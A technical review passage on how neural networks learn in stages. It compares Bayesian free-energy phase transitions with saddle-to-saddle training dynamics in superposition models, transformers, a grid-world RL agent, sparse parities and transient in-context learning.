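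The numerical match is less reliable than it looks. The paper's likelihood contains half the squared error, but its free-energy calculation uses the full squared error. If the sampler used the likelihood as printed, the rule would predict a transition at about 1,320 examples, and the match with 601 would be partly a coincidence. The calculation also includes only the prior's contribution to the bounded terms. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that the transition exists than that the formula is accurate.

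Sampling worked only for a limited range of dataset sizes. Below about 400 examples, many samples were too far from any known critical point to classify reliably. At 4,000 examples, most chains stayed in the phase where they started.

### Training runs that start at simple solutions

Chen and colleagues trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples in two sets of runs. The first set had 30 runs, which started at a 4-gon with small random changes to the weights. They chose this start so that training would soon pass through critical points with high loss, which made transitions easier to see. About a quarter of these runs had a transition. The second set had 400 runs, which started from samples of the posterior given only 100 examples.

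In both sets, the loss plateaued at the values of known critical points. Chen and colleagues list eight kinds of transition, and the estimated $\lambda$ rose in all of them. Seven begin at a variant of the 4-gon with positive biases on ignored features, or with large negative biases that switch off some of the four corners.

The starting points made this result more likely. A posterior for 100 examples favors simple phases, and a run that starts in one can gain much more complexity than it can lose. The experiments also do not show which critical points a network would visit if it started from small random weights.

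The available critical points made the result even more likely. Chen and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for 18 families of critical points. These families form 153 pairs, and the family with lower loss has the lower estimated $\lambda$ in only two of them. Almost any method that moves among these points to lower loss would therefore show the loss falling in steps and $\lambda$ rising in steps, even if it had no connection to Bayesian inference.

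### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues proposed that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents, meaning that if training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior also has a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. They tested this by comparing free energies. Six of the eight observed transitions appeared to have an antecedent. The other two were inconclusive because their predicted critical sample sizes were so small that slight errors in $\lambda$ or in the bounded terms could remove the transition.

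The hypothesis does not require every Bayesian transition to have a counterpart in training, so the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which never appeared in training, does not contradict it. Chen and colleagues suggest that such phases may be far apart or separated by high barriers. In the observed runs, the pentagon instead changed into a pentagon with a positive bias, which is a local minimum. Gradient flow cannot leave it, and SGD would need enough noise to cross a barrier.

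A Bayesian antecedent can also exist while barely affecting the posterior. The hypothesis requires only that two phases swap order in free energy, even if a third phase has nearly all the probability. The pentagon and its positive-bias version swap order at about 1,600 examples, where the same formula gives each only about six billionths of the hexagon's probability.

A network can satisfy the hypothesis even if it learns features in the opposite order from the posterior. The earlier diagonal network with two features is an example. Both of its steps lower the loss and raise $\lambda$, so both have Bayesian antecedents.

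A stricter test is whether the critical sample sizes increase in the order in which training makes the transitions. This requires each step to reduce the loss by less per unit of added $\lambda$ than the step before it. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in their sequences. For example, the critical sample size is about 380 for the step from a 4-gon with one positive bias to the pentagon, and near 1,600 for the next step. This is better evidence than the rise in $\lambda$ alone, although a process that took the largest available drop in loss first would often produce the same pattern.

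The values of $\lambda$ for the 4-gons are also uncertain. Second derivatives of the loss there depend on the direction of approach, so the loss is not analytic and Watanabe's theorem does not directly apply. Chen and colleagues therefore used sampling estimates. They discarded sampling chains that often found lower loss than the starting point, and adjusted the step size by hand for each group of critical points. The steps were up to 100 times smaller for the simplest 4-gons than for the hexagon, but the number of steps was the same. With smaller steps, the sampler may explore less, which can itself lower the estimate. An exact analysis of the four-feature model suggests the general ordering is real, since the possible values of $\lambda$ fall as more corners are switched off.

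During training they could not tune the sampler for each checkpoint, and some estimates were negative. Even with tuning, the estimate for the pentagon with a positive bias was 9.9, while the exact value is 8.5.

### A shared loss can explain the match

Chen and colleagues say the same critical points appear in the posterior and in training for a reason. Phases of the posterior form around these points, and training slows down near them because the gradient vanishes there. Both explanations therefore predict the same phases, but this does not mean that a change in the posterior's preferred phase causes the network to move.

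In the softmax attention model of Lavie and colleagues, the most probable attention pattern under the posterior jumps at about 300 training sequences, from attending equally to all tokens to copying the previous token. Networks trained with Adam made the same jump. In the limit that Lavie and colleagues study, finding the most probable pattern amounts to minimizing the same objective as gradient flow with weight decay, so trained networks can match the posterior by reaching the same minimum.

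They also report that adding data has a similar effect to training for longer. As the number of sequences grows, a model with linear attention first ignores the context, then attends to all of it equally, and finally copies the previous token. Edelman and colleagues had earlier found corresponding stages within single training runs of two-layer transformers. The stages occur in the same order but in different models, and neither study maps training steps to dataset sizes.

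### Transformers whose estimated complexity falls

For larger networks, nobody can list the critical points or sample the full posterior. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates $\lambda$ throughout the training of two transformers, a language model with about 3 million weights and one with about 50,000 that performs linear regression. The regression model sees example inputs and outputs from a new linear rule each time and has to predict the next output. Using such examples without further training is called in-context learning.

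They placed the boundaries between stages where the curve of estimated $\lambda$ was briefly flat. Then they looked for changes in what the model did and how it worked.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | predicts the next token from the current one | rose |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | learns common short phrases and uses token positions | rose |
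| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | starts forming heads that attend to the previous token | fell |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | forms induction heads | rose |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | learns to predict zero every time | rose |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | learns to use the examples it sees | rose |
| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | many weights in the final normalization layer go to zero | fell |
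| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | the same collapse spreads to earlier layers | fell |

Each model also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change. Other training runs divided into similar stages.

The two late regression stages are a problem for the antecedent hypothesis because performance on typical sequences kept improving while the estimate of $\lambda$ fell. Ignoring bounded terms, no Bayesian transition lowers both the loss and $\lambda$. So if the estimates are right and these stages count as moves between phases, they have no Bayesian antecedent.

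Saddle-to-saddle theory does not explain them either, because in linear networks each step adds complexity. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that part of the fall comes from the collapse of normalization weights, which stops the output from depending on many other weights. Noise could also have moved the weights toward more degenerate solutions, as in the theory of drift among minima with equal loss, but that theory assumes the loss stays constant. The fall in the third language stage is harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that it may involve interactions between attention heads.

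The estimates require caution because most checkpoints are not at local minima. A strong pull toward the checkpoint kept the estimates stable, but stable estimates are not necessarily learning coefficients. For the language model, the product $n\beta$ in the estimator was only about 22, and the pull strength $\gamma$ was at least 100. By the earlier formula for a strong pull, a direction then contributes half its full value only if its curvature is at least 4.6. The estimates therefore describe the loss on a coarse scale, and flatter directions contribute little. Still, the estimates contain information that standard curvature measures miss. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear stage boundaries.

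The study measured whether complexity rises and falls alongside changes in the network. It did not compute critical sample sizes or compare the posterior at different amounts of data, so it could not test the antecedent hypothesis directly. A preprint version is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). The published version replaces "Drives" with "and" in the title, and its abstract calls the evidence "suggestive". This wording fits the results better, since Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

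### Reinforcement learning in a grid

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (January 2026, revised November) extends the test to an agent that learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible one, and proves a free-energy formula for the resulting posterior.

In the experiment, a virtual mouse moves through an $11\times11$ grid to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Reaching it in $T$ steps earns $0.98^{T-1}$, so faster routes score higher. A convolutional network trained by policy gradients usually went through three phases:

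1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the corner, passing through the cheese when that is on the way.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

In 25 runs with different random seeds, the mean estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28.4 (standard deviation 5.7) in the first phase to 126.2 (47.0) in the second and 328.7 (85.2) in the third. The weights grew steadily, so their size does not explain the jumps in the estimate. Within the third phase, the estimate slowly fell in every run, even though the agent's behavior hardly changed.

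Training skipped the second phase when the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes. A slower decline in reward also delayed the switch from the first phase to the second. Both explanations can account for this delay. With a slower decline, wasted moves reduce the reward less, so the switch improves it less. This raises the critical sample size and probably weakens the gradient too.

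The estimates also allow the stricter test of order. If the time limit is long enough not to matter, the rules of the game give average rewards of about 0.35, 0.49 and 0.86 for ideal versions of the three phases. The first switch raises reward by 0.14 and $\lambda$ by 98, and the second raises them by 0.37 and 203. The transition rule then gives critical sample sizes of about 6,100 episodes for the first switch and 4,600 for the second, the reverse of their order in training. The posterior would jump from the first phase to the third at about 5,000 episodes and never favor the second.

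The paper compares the same two ratios for a different purpose, to show that the $\lambda$ estimate does not simply track regret. Across the 23 runs with all three phases, the first switch added significantly more $\lambda$ per unit of reward than the second ($p\approx0.0001$), a difference that reverses the order. Both switches still have Bayesian antecedents, so the hypothesis passes in its weak form even though the order does not match.

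This reversal is not firm evidence against the Bayesian account. The free-energy formula needs an extra condition at local minima that are not global, and the first two phases may not be minima. The bounded terms could also be large in a network of this size. Finally, the order would match training again if the true $\lambda$ of the second phase were 13% below its estimate, and in the superposition model the estimate for the pentagon with a positive bias was off by 17%.

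## Sparse parities and staircase functions

The Bayesian account measures how hard a function is to learn by the number of examples needed, while saddle-to-saddle theory measures it by training time. For instance, a handful of examples is enough to identify a parity, but gradient descent can take a very long time to learn one.

Each input is a list of $d$ independent bits, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. A $k$-parity is the product of $k$ of these bits. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ is $-1$ when an odd number of the three bits are $-1$. A parity is sparse if $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The learner has to work out from labeled inputs which $k$ bits are in the product.

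### Few examples, many training steps

With $d=100$ and $k=3$ there are 161,700 candidates, so identifying the correct one requires about 17 bits of information. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so each noiseless example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The expected number of wrong candidates left is below one after 18 examples and about 0.01 after 24.

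A computer can check this many candidates almost instantly. For larger $k$ the list becomes too long to check, but each noiseless example gives a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can find the parity from little more than $d$ examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that Gaussian elimination fails if even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that the number of steps any method needs then grows as a power of $d$, with an exponent proportional to $k$.

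Two different parities agree on half of all inputs, which makes them easy to tell apart but hard for gradient descent to find. The guess $x_1x_2x_4$ has two of the three bits right but is correct no more often than a coin toss, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

The gradient has the same problem. Take a neuron that computes $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ and a target $y=x_1x_2x_3$. While the network's output is still negligible, the signal that moves $w_1$ is

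$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,x_1\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[x_2x_3\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\bigr],$$

because $x_1^2=1$. This average is nonzero only if the slope $\sigma'$ depends jointly on $x_2$ and $x_3$. For a smooth activation function, it is approximately a constant times $w_2w_3$. Typical initial weights have size $1/\sqrt d$, here 0.1, so the signal is about 0.01. For the weight of an irrelevant bit, it is about $w_1w_2w_3w_4$, or 0.0001. The gradient from a single example is of order one, so a signal of 0.01 becomes visible only after averaging over about 10,000 examples. For a general $k$, the signal has size $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ and takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples to detect.

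Lower bounds suggest that no choice of network avoids this. They apply to statistical-query learners, which can't see individual examples and can only ask for averages over the data, each with a small error. Barak and colleagues point out that such a learner needs on the order of $d^k$ queries when the error is constant. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) showed that a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry reaches the corresponding limit.

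The bounds depend on the error in the averages. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), SGD with sufficiently precise gradients can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination, if the network is designed for that purpose. Ordinary networks with random initial weights lack that structure.

### Progress that the loss does not show

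Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With at least one learning rate, every configuration found the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most architectures, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly.

Three results suggest that such a curve does not come from a random search that eventually succeeds by chance. A random search's first success is most likely to come at the very start, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times even when trained on different examples. Making the network wider stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons.

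The largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily throughout the plateau, even though the loss stayed flat. Barak and colleagues call this hidden progress and trace it to the difference in gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits. For a 4-parity on 101 bits and a ReLU neuron whose weights all equal one, the average gradient has magnitude 0.0004 for a relevant weight and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one.

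They also solved a simplified network that divides the bits into $k$ groups, with one relevant bit in each, and multiplies together one linear function per group. Suppose there are four groups of 100 bits and every weight starts at one. With a loss that rewards only the correlation between output and label, gradient flow leaves the irrelevant weights unchanged, and each relevant weight obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^3.$$

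The error stays above 49% until $w$ passes 5, and it reaches zero when $w$ passes 99. The first stage takes 96% of the total time, even though the relevant weights grow fivefold during it. Barak and colleagues proved that for $k\ge3$, this share approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

The long wait is again the time it takes to leave a saddle. If the relevant weights were exactly zero, their gradients would be zero too. Random initial weights are about $1/\sqrt d$ away from that point, so increasing the number of input bits $d$ lengthens the wait, as reducing the initialization scale did in earlier examples. A network with ordinary initial weights can therefore have long plateaus if its inputs have many dimensions.

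### Staircase functions and the leap

Adding terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained a five-layer network on 30 bits with the target

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

The network learned this function almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of degree. With the same settings, it made no progress when the target was the last term alone.

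The difference comes from the gradient. For the staircase target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, the first term gives $w_1$ a signal of order one from the start. The second term gives $w_2$ a signal proportional to $w_1$, which is no longer small once $w_1$ has grown. The third term then gives $w_3$ a signal proportional to $w_1w_2$. With the parity $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, each weight's signal is proportional to the product of the other two, which both start at 0.1. Learning one term of the staircase speeds up the next, whereas the modes of a linear network with aligned weights grow independently.

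*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced the leap to measure how large the steps of such a staircase are. For a given order of the target's terms, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds to those already seen. The leap of the function is the smallest such value over all orders. For example, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ has leap 4, because the last term adds four new variables.

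They conjectured that a fully connected network trained by SGD on a fresh example at each step needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step updates $d$ weights per neuron, so the total training time is about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$. Kernel methods, which fit a linear model on fixed features, need about $d^D$ examples for a target of degree $D$. The table compares the two approaches for $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

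| Target | Leap | SGD steps | Examples for a kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | 100 | 100,000,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The number of steps needed to learn a parity is the training time divided by the step size. If the parity's relevant weights all have size $m$, they grow roughly as $dm/dt=m^{k-1}$. Starting from $1/\sqrt d$, this takes about $d^{(k-2)/2}$ units of time for $k\ge3$, or 10 units in the running example. The noise from single examples accumulates over the run and must stay below the initial size of the weights, which limits the step size to about $d^{-k/2}$, here 0.001. Learning the parity therefore takes about $d^{k-1}$ steps, or 10,000.

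### What the theorem covers

The conjecture covers networks of any depth, with random bits or Gaussian numbers as inputs, provided the target depends on a fixed number of variables. It excludes some special choices of coefficients because earlier work found leap-1 functions on bits that two-layer networks fail to learn at the expected speed.

The proof by Abbe and colleagues covers much less. It applies to two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and Gaussian inputs, and to targets in which each term contains all the variables of the one before. Each term must also add a leap of at least 2, which excludes $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$. A 2022 paper by the same three researchers had already dealt with leap 1. Training must fit the first layer before the second and use projection to keep the weights within bounds. With Gaussian inputs, the leap also depends on powers, so the polynomial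 $z^3-3z$ has leap 3 although it contains only one variable.

Under these conditions, the first layer learns the variables of one term after another. The loss stays flat at each saddle while the network learns the next group of variables, then drops once the network can fit the new term. With a constant step size, the theorem gives the correct total training time but overestimates the time spent at the shorter plateaus. To get the expected time for each leap, Abbe and colleagues had to vary the step size and assume that the leaps increase in size during training.

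The experiments used ordinary training and followed the pattern more closely than the theorem guarantees. With $d = 100$ bits and a target whose terms contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, a network of 300 neurons learned the terms in that order, after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, which match leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. For the target $x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$, the plateaus became clearer as the number of bits rose from 50 to 400.

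A function with the staircase property need not produce a staircase-shaped loss curve. In an experiment with the target $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ and 50 input bits, a two-layer network found all three variables in under 5,000 steps without stopping at a saddle. After finding the variables, a network must still fit the terms built from them. With Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the same three variables but then struggled to fit the terms, while a five-layer network fit them faster.

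### What a Bayesian learner would do

A Bayesian learner that spreads its prior evenly over all 161,700 parities needs about 18 noiseless examples. If it instead considers every staircase function of the form $x_a+x_ax_b+x_ax_bx_c$, it has six times as many candidates. But these functions take four values instead of two, so each example rules out more candidates on average. The last candidates ruled out are usually those with only $x_b$ wrong, which agree with the target on three quarters of all inputs, and about 16 examples are enough to eliminate them. The parity therefore needs only about 1.1 times as many examples as the staircase, but it takes about 100 times as many SGD steps. The posterior has no counterpart to the search that slows down training on the parity.

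The order of learning can reverse. Suppose the target is $0.3x_4+x_1x_2x_3$ with Gaussian noise of variance one, where the two coefficients are given but the variables in each term are unknown. Choosing one variable out of 100 adds $\ln100=4.6$ to the free energy. Including the linear term lowers the loss by 0.045 per example, so it reduces the total free energy after about 102 examples. Choosing three variables adds 12.0, but the parity lowers the loss by 0.5 per example, so it reduces the total after about 24.

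Gradient flow learns the terms in the opposite order. Again ignoring constants, the weight on $x_4$ takes about 3 units of time to reach ordinary size, while the parity's weights take 10. With 10,000 bits, the times are about 3 and 100, while the sample sizes only double, to 205 and 52. Standardizing the inputs removed the conflict between the two orders in the earlier linear example, but it cannot help here because every input already has variance one.

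That calculation puts a prior on functions, whereas the free energy in singular learning theory comes from a prior on weights, which can give very different sample sizes. No exact value of $\lambda$ appears to be known for a network that has learned a parity, but $\lambda$ has a simple upper bound. The sum of $k$ bits takes only $k+1$ values, and *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses this to write a $k$-parity with $k+1$ threshold units, which output $+1$ or $-1$. The same number of typical smooth units is also enough. For $k=3$ and $d=100$, that is four units with 102 weights each (counting biases), or 408 weights. Since $\lambda$ is at most half the number of weights, it is at most 204.

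If $\lambda$ were that high, the transition rule would put the switch from the zero function to the parity at about 3,300 examples with unit noise, compared with 24 for the prior on functions. More examples are needed because 97 weights in each unit have to be constrained close to zero by the data, while the prior on functions has this constraint built in. The true number could be much lower than 3,300, and the bounded terms may be large with so many weights.

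All 3-parities have the same $\lambda$, because renumbering the inputs turns a network for one triple of bits into a network for any other. This symmetry means $\lambda$ also cannot explain differences between 3-parities, though it can rank different ways of computing the same one.

Sampling gives some direct evidence about the posterior over weights. Göring and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to sample the weights of a ReLU network with 512 hidden units, whose target was a 4-parity on 35 bits. The network's output had no measurable correlation with the parity until the dataset reached a critical size between 100 and 1,000 examples, when the correlation rose abruptly. A learner with a uniform prior over the 52,360 possible 4-parities would need about 16 noiseless examples. After the transition, only nine of the 512 units correlated strongly with the target. In the limit of infinite width,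 where hidden units keep their prior distribution, the correlation rises smoothly, without a transition.

A Langevin sampler follows gradients, as SGD does, so it might find the parity late because the search is slow, even if the posterior already favors it. Göring and colleagues also approximated the posterior without following a training path, by treating each neuron as responding to the average of the others. This calculation gave an abrupt transition too, and it predicted the learning curves accurately once they let each input have its own prior variance. The transition is therefore probably a property of the posterior. However, they average the loss over examples, so their critical size is not directly comparable with the one in the transition rule. They also leave the connection to training dynamics open.

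### Reusing data and changing the loss

The leap describes training with the squared error on fresh examples, where the label enters the gradient only as a multiplier of some function of the input. Transforming the label first can extract more information from it. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) notes that for many polynomial targets, such a transformation reduces the number of examples needed to about $d$.

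*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that gradient descent can do this without any explicit transformation if it uses the same examples twice. The first step adds a small multiple of each input to the weights, in proportion to its label. When the network processes the same example again, its response depends on that label, so the second gradient contains nonlinear functions of the label.

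For example, take the target $y=z^3-3z$, where $z$ is the component of a Gaussian input along one unknown direction. The average of $yz$ is zero, so the first gradient does not reveal the direction, but the average of $y^3z$ is 324. In a simulation with 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, gradient descent on a repeated batch began to align with the direction after two steps, while gradient descent on fresh batches made no progress.

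This result disproved a second conjecture by Abbe and colleagues, that reusing data would lower the number of examples needed only to about $d^{\max(\text{leap}/2,\,1)}$. Dandi and colleagues proved that, for a large class of targets, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough, whatever the leap. Their proof assumes a frozen second layer and large batches. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) found a similar effect in ordinary SGD with several passes through the data.

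Changing the loss also helps. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) defines a separate leap for each loss function. With the absolute error, gradients can detect anything that general statistical queries can. For example, the function $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_4 + x_1x_3x_4 + x_2x_3x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ of four bits has leap 3 for the squared error but leap 1 for the absolute error, because the square of the label contains the term $2(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$, which reveals every variable separately.

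Neither method helps with a pure parity. Its label is always $+1$ or $-1$, so any function of the label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Joshi and colleagues proved that general statistical queries are no more powerful than correlational queries for any target with such labels. Dandi and colleagues found the same obstacle for the product $z_1z_2z_3$ of Gaussian inputs. Flipping the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ leaves the product unchanged but reverses $z_1$, so no function of the label correlates with $z_1$ alone.

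The leap therefore depends on the training method as well as the target. Reusing a batch does not change the data or the posterior, but it can remove a plateau whose length would otherwise grow as a power of $d$.

### Noisy parities in MLPs and transformers

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks, on parities of half the input bits. Both learned the parity on 16 bits from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the MLP could learn parities on up to 22 bits.

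For the transformer, more data could make the result worse. The table shows its accuracy on an 18-bit parity after 10,000 training steps.

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% |

The transformer memorized the labels of 2,400 examples but could not fit a training set of 80,000. In all three cases, a Bayesian learner choosing among the 48,620 possible parities would have had far more data than it needed. Training time limited the transformer. When Paren raised the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the parity perfectly from 80,000 examples. On 22 bits, more varied data still slowed it down. Training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples but 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps.

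The label transformations that Dandi and colleagues describe cannot explain this benefit of repetition, since parity labels have only two values. Paren suggests that more varied data may make the gradient noisier relative to its signal, but did not test this.

When some labels were wrong, the transformer performed better than the MLP, which tended to memorize the errors. The MLP did better on parities of many bits. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different regularization and a different learning rate.

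Paren also trained the networks on data containing both easy and reliable features. Five parities on a few bits each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one parity on more bits predicted it perfectly. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost completely. But when the weak parities had four or six bits each, both struggled to use the perfect one once it had ten bits or more. A ten-bit input has only 252 parities of five bits, and about 16 examples would usually be enough to identify the right one.

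## Structures that form during training and then dissolve

In most of the examples so far, a network keeps what it has learned and adds to it. Diagonal networks are an exception when their coefficients return to zero, and larger networks can lose whole abilities. A transient structure is a way of computing outputs that a network uses for part of its training and then stops using.

Sometimes a more complex solution with lower loss replaces a simpler one, which is the direction the Bayesian transition rule allows. The best-known example of a simpler solution replacing a more complex one is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later learns a general rule that fits them equally well. The falling $\lambda$ estimates in transformers may be another example.

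The rule allows no transition between solutions of equal loss, but Carroll and colleagues note in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the smaller terms of the free energy could still produce one. For example, if these terms make the memorizing solution's free energy lower by 5 and its $\lambda$ is higher by 1, the two solutions tie when $\log n=5$, at about 148 examples. Most of the detailed evidence, however, concerns transitions from simple solutions to complex ones.

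### Two ways to solve a regression problem in context

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 input-output pairs. Within a sequence, every output is the same linear function of its eight-number input, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.125$. The network predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. The linear function, called the task, comes from a list of $M$ tasks $t_1,\dots,t_M$ that the researchers drew from a Gaussian distribution before training.

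A network can ignore the list and estimate the task from the earlier pairs alone. The best way to do this is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat t=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

where $X$ holds the earlier inputs and $Y$ the earlier outputs. This works equally well for tasks that are not on the list. The memorizing solution averages the listed tasks instead, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs:

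$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_j(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

Suppose the input is a single number and the list contains the slopes 1 and −0.5. After one noiseless example at $x=1$ from a task with slope 1, the memorizing solution estimates a slope of almost exactly 1, and ridge regression estimates 0.89. If the true slope is 2, ridge regression estimates 1.78, but the memorizing solution still estimates 1. Memorizing gives the lowest possible training loss for any finite list, but it fails on new tasks.

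The experiment trained 24 networks from the same initial weights, varying the number of tasks $M$ from one to unlimited. Networks with 128 tasks or fewer ended close to the memorizing solution, the two with 182 and 256 tasks ended between that solution and ridge regression, and those with 362 or more ended close to ridge regression.

The transient solution appeared in networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks. Their loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as they specialized. This loss was lowest after 2,570 steps with 16 tasks, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

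To see whether predictions on familiar tasks also changed direction, Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's outputs on 512 sequences from a task that all the lists shared, at about 2,200 points in each training run. They then applied principal component analysis to all the runs together. The first component mostly followed training progress, and the second separated ridge regression from memorizing. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to the memorizing solution. As the number of tasks grew, the paths bent further toward ridge regression before turning away, and above the threshold they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

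Such plots need careful interpretation, because even a random walk can produce smooth curves with turning points when plotted this way. These two components also explained only 27.5% of the variance. The turns are convincing mainly because they coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks.

### The free-energy explanation

Carroll and colleagues explain these results with the same rule that gives the critical sample size, $n\,\Delta L=\Delta\lambda\log n$. With very few tasks, they expect the memorizing solution to have both lower loss and lower $\lambda$ than ridge regression, so the posterior never favors ridge regression. With more tasks, the memorizing solution must store a longer list, which raises its $\lambda$ above that of ridge regression. The posterior then favors ridge regression at first and memorizing later. With very many tasks, the two solutions make nearly the same predictions,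 so $\Delta L$ is small, $\Delta\lambda$ is large, and the switch requires a very large sample.

For example, if $\Delta L=1$ and $\Delta\lambda=1{,}000$, the critical sample size is about 9,100. If a longer list halves the loss gap and doubles the difference in $\lambda$, the critical size rises to about 42,600.

The measurements support the first part of this explanation. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorizing networks at the end of training rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks around the point where transience began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the networks trained on more tasks than this may have only partly learned the memorizing solution. The estimates also describe the loss on a coarse scale, because the estimator used $n\beta=30$, whereas $n/\log n$ for the 154 million training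 sequences would be about eight million.

A rough calculation shows that the rule does not explain the timing unless a training sequence counts for much less than a Bayesian example. Ridge regression cannot determine eight coefficients from fewer than eight pairs, whereas three or four pairs are usually enough to identify one of 64 listed tasks. Averaged over all 16 predictions, the squared errors of the two methods differ by about 1. The network trained on 64 tasks began to move away from ridge regression after about 9.4 million sequences. For the rule to give that number, $\lambda$ would have to differ between the two solutions by almost 600,000, nearly half the largest value possible for a network of this size.

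The rule also doesn't explain why transience didn't occur with the largest lists. Memorizing has the lower loss for any finite list, so the posterior must eventually favor it. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. They also couldn't always see the switch in $\lambda$ within a run. The estimate jumped in some networks with relatively few tasks at about the time the networks left ridge regression. In networks closer to the threshold, the jump was weak or absent, possibly because many weights were collapsing to zero at the same time.

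### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found a similar pattern in classification. In their data, a network could predict a label either by copying it from the context or by remembering it from training. The ability to use new labels in the context appeared early and then faded, while the training loss kept falling.

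To find out why, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer, attention-only transformer (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). Each sequence shows two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third that the network has to label. The third always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. There are 12,800 classes, and each keeps its label throughout training.

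Swapping the two labels in a test sequence reveals which strategy the network uses. It gives the swapped label if it copies from the context and the label from training if it relies on memory. Copying dominated early in training, but the network shifted toward memory between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and in the end it almost always gave the remembered label.

The final strategy relied on the context as well as memory. The network could reliably pick the remembered label only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. This strategy used the same second-layer heads as copying. In the first layer, however, heads that had passed information from each character to the label after it now made each label attend to itself.

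The final strategy helped the temporary one form because they shared a second layer. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only copying could solve, and it stayed on a long plateau. It learned to copy quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. But the strategies also competed for the first layer, and once the hybrid was fully formed, copying did not reappear on the original data.

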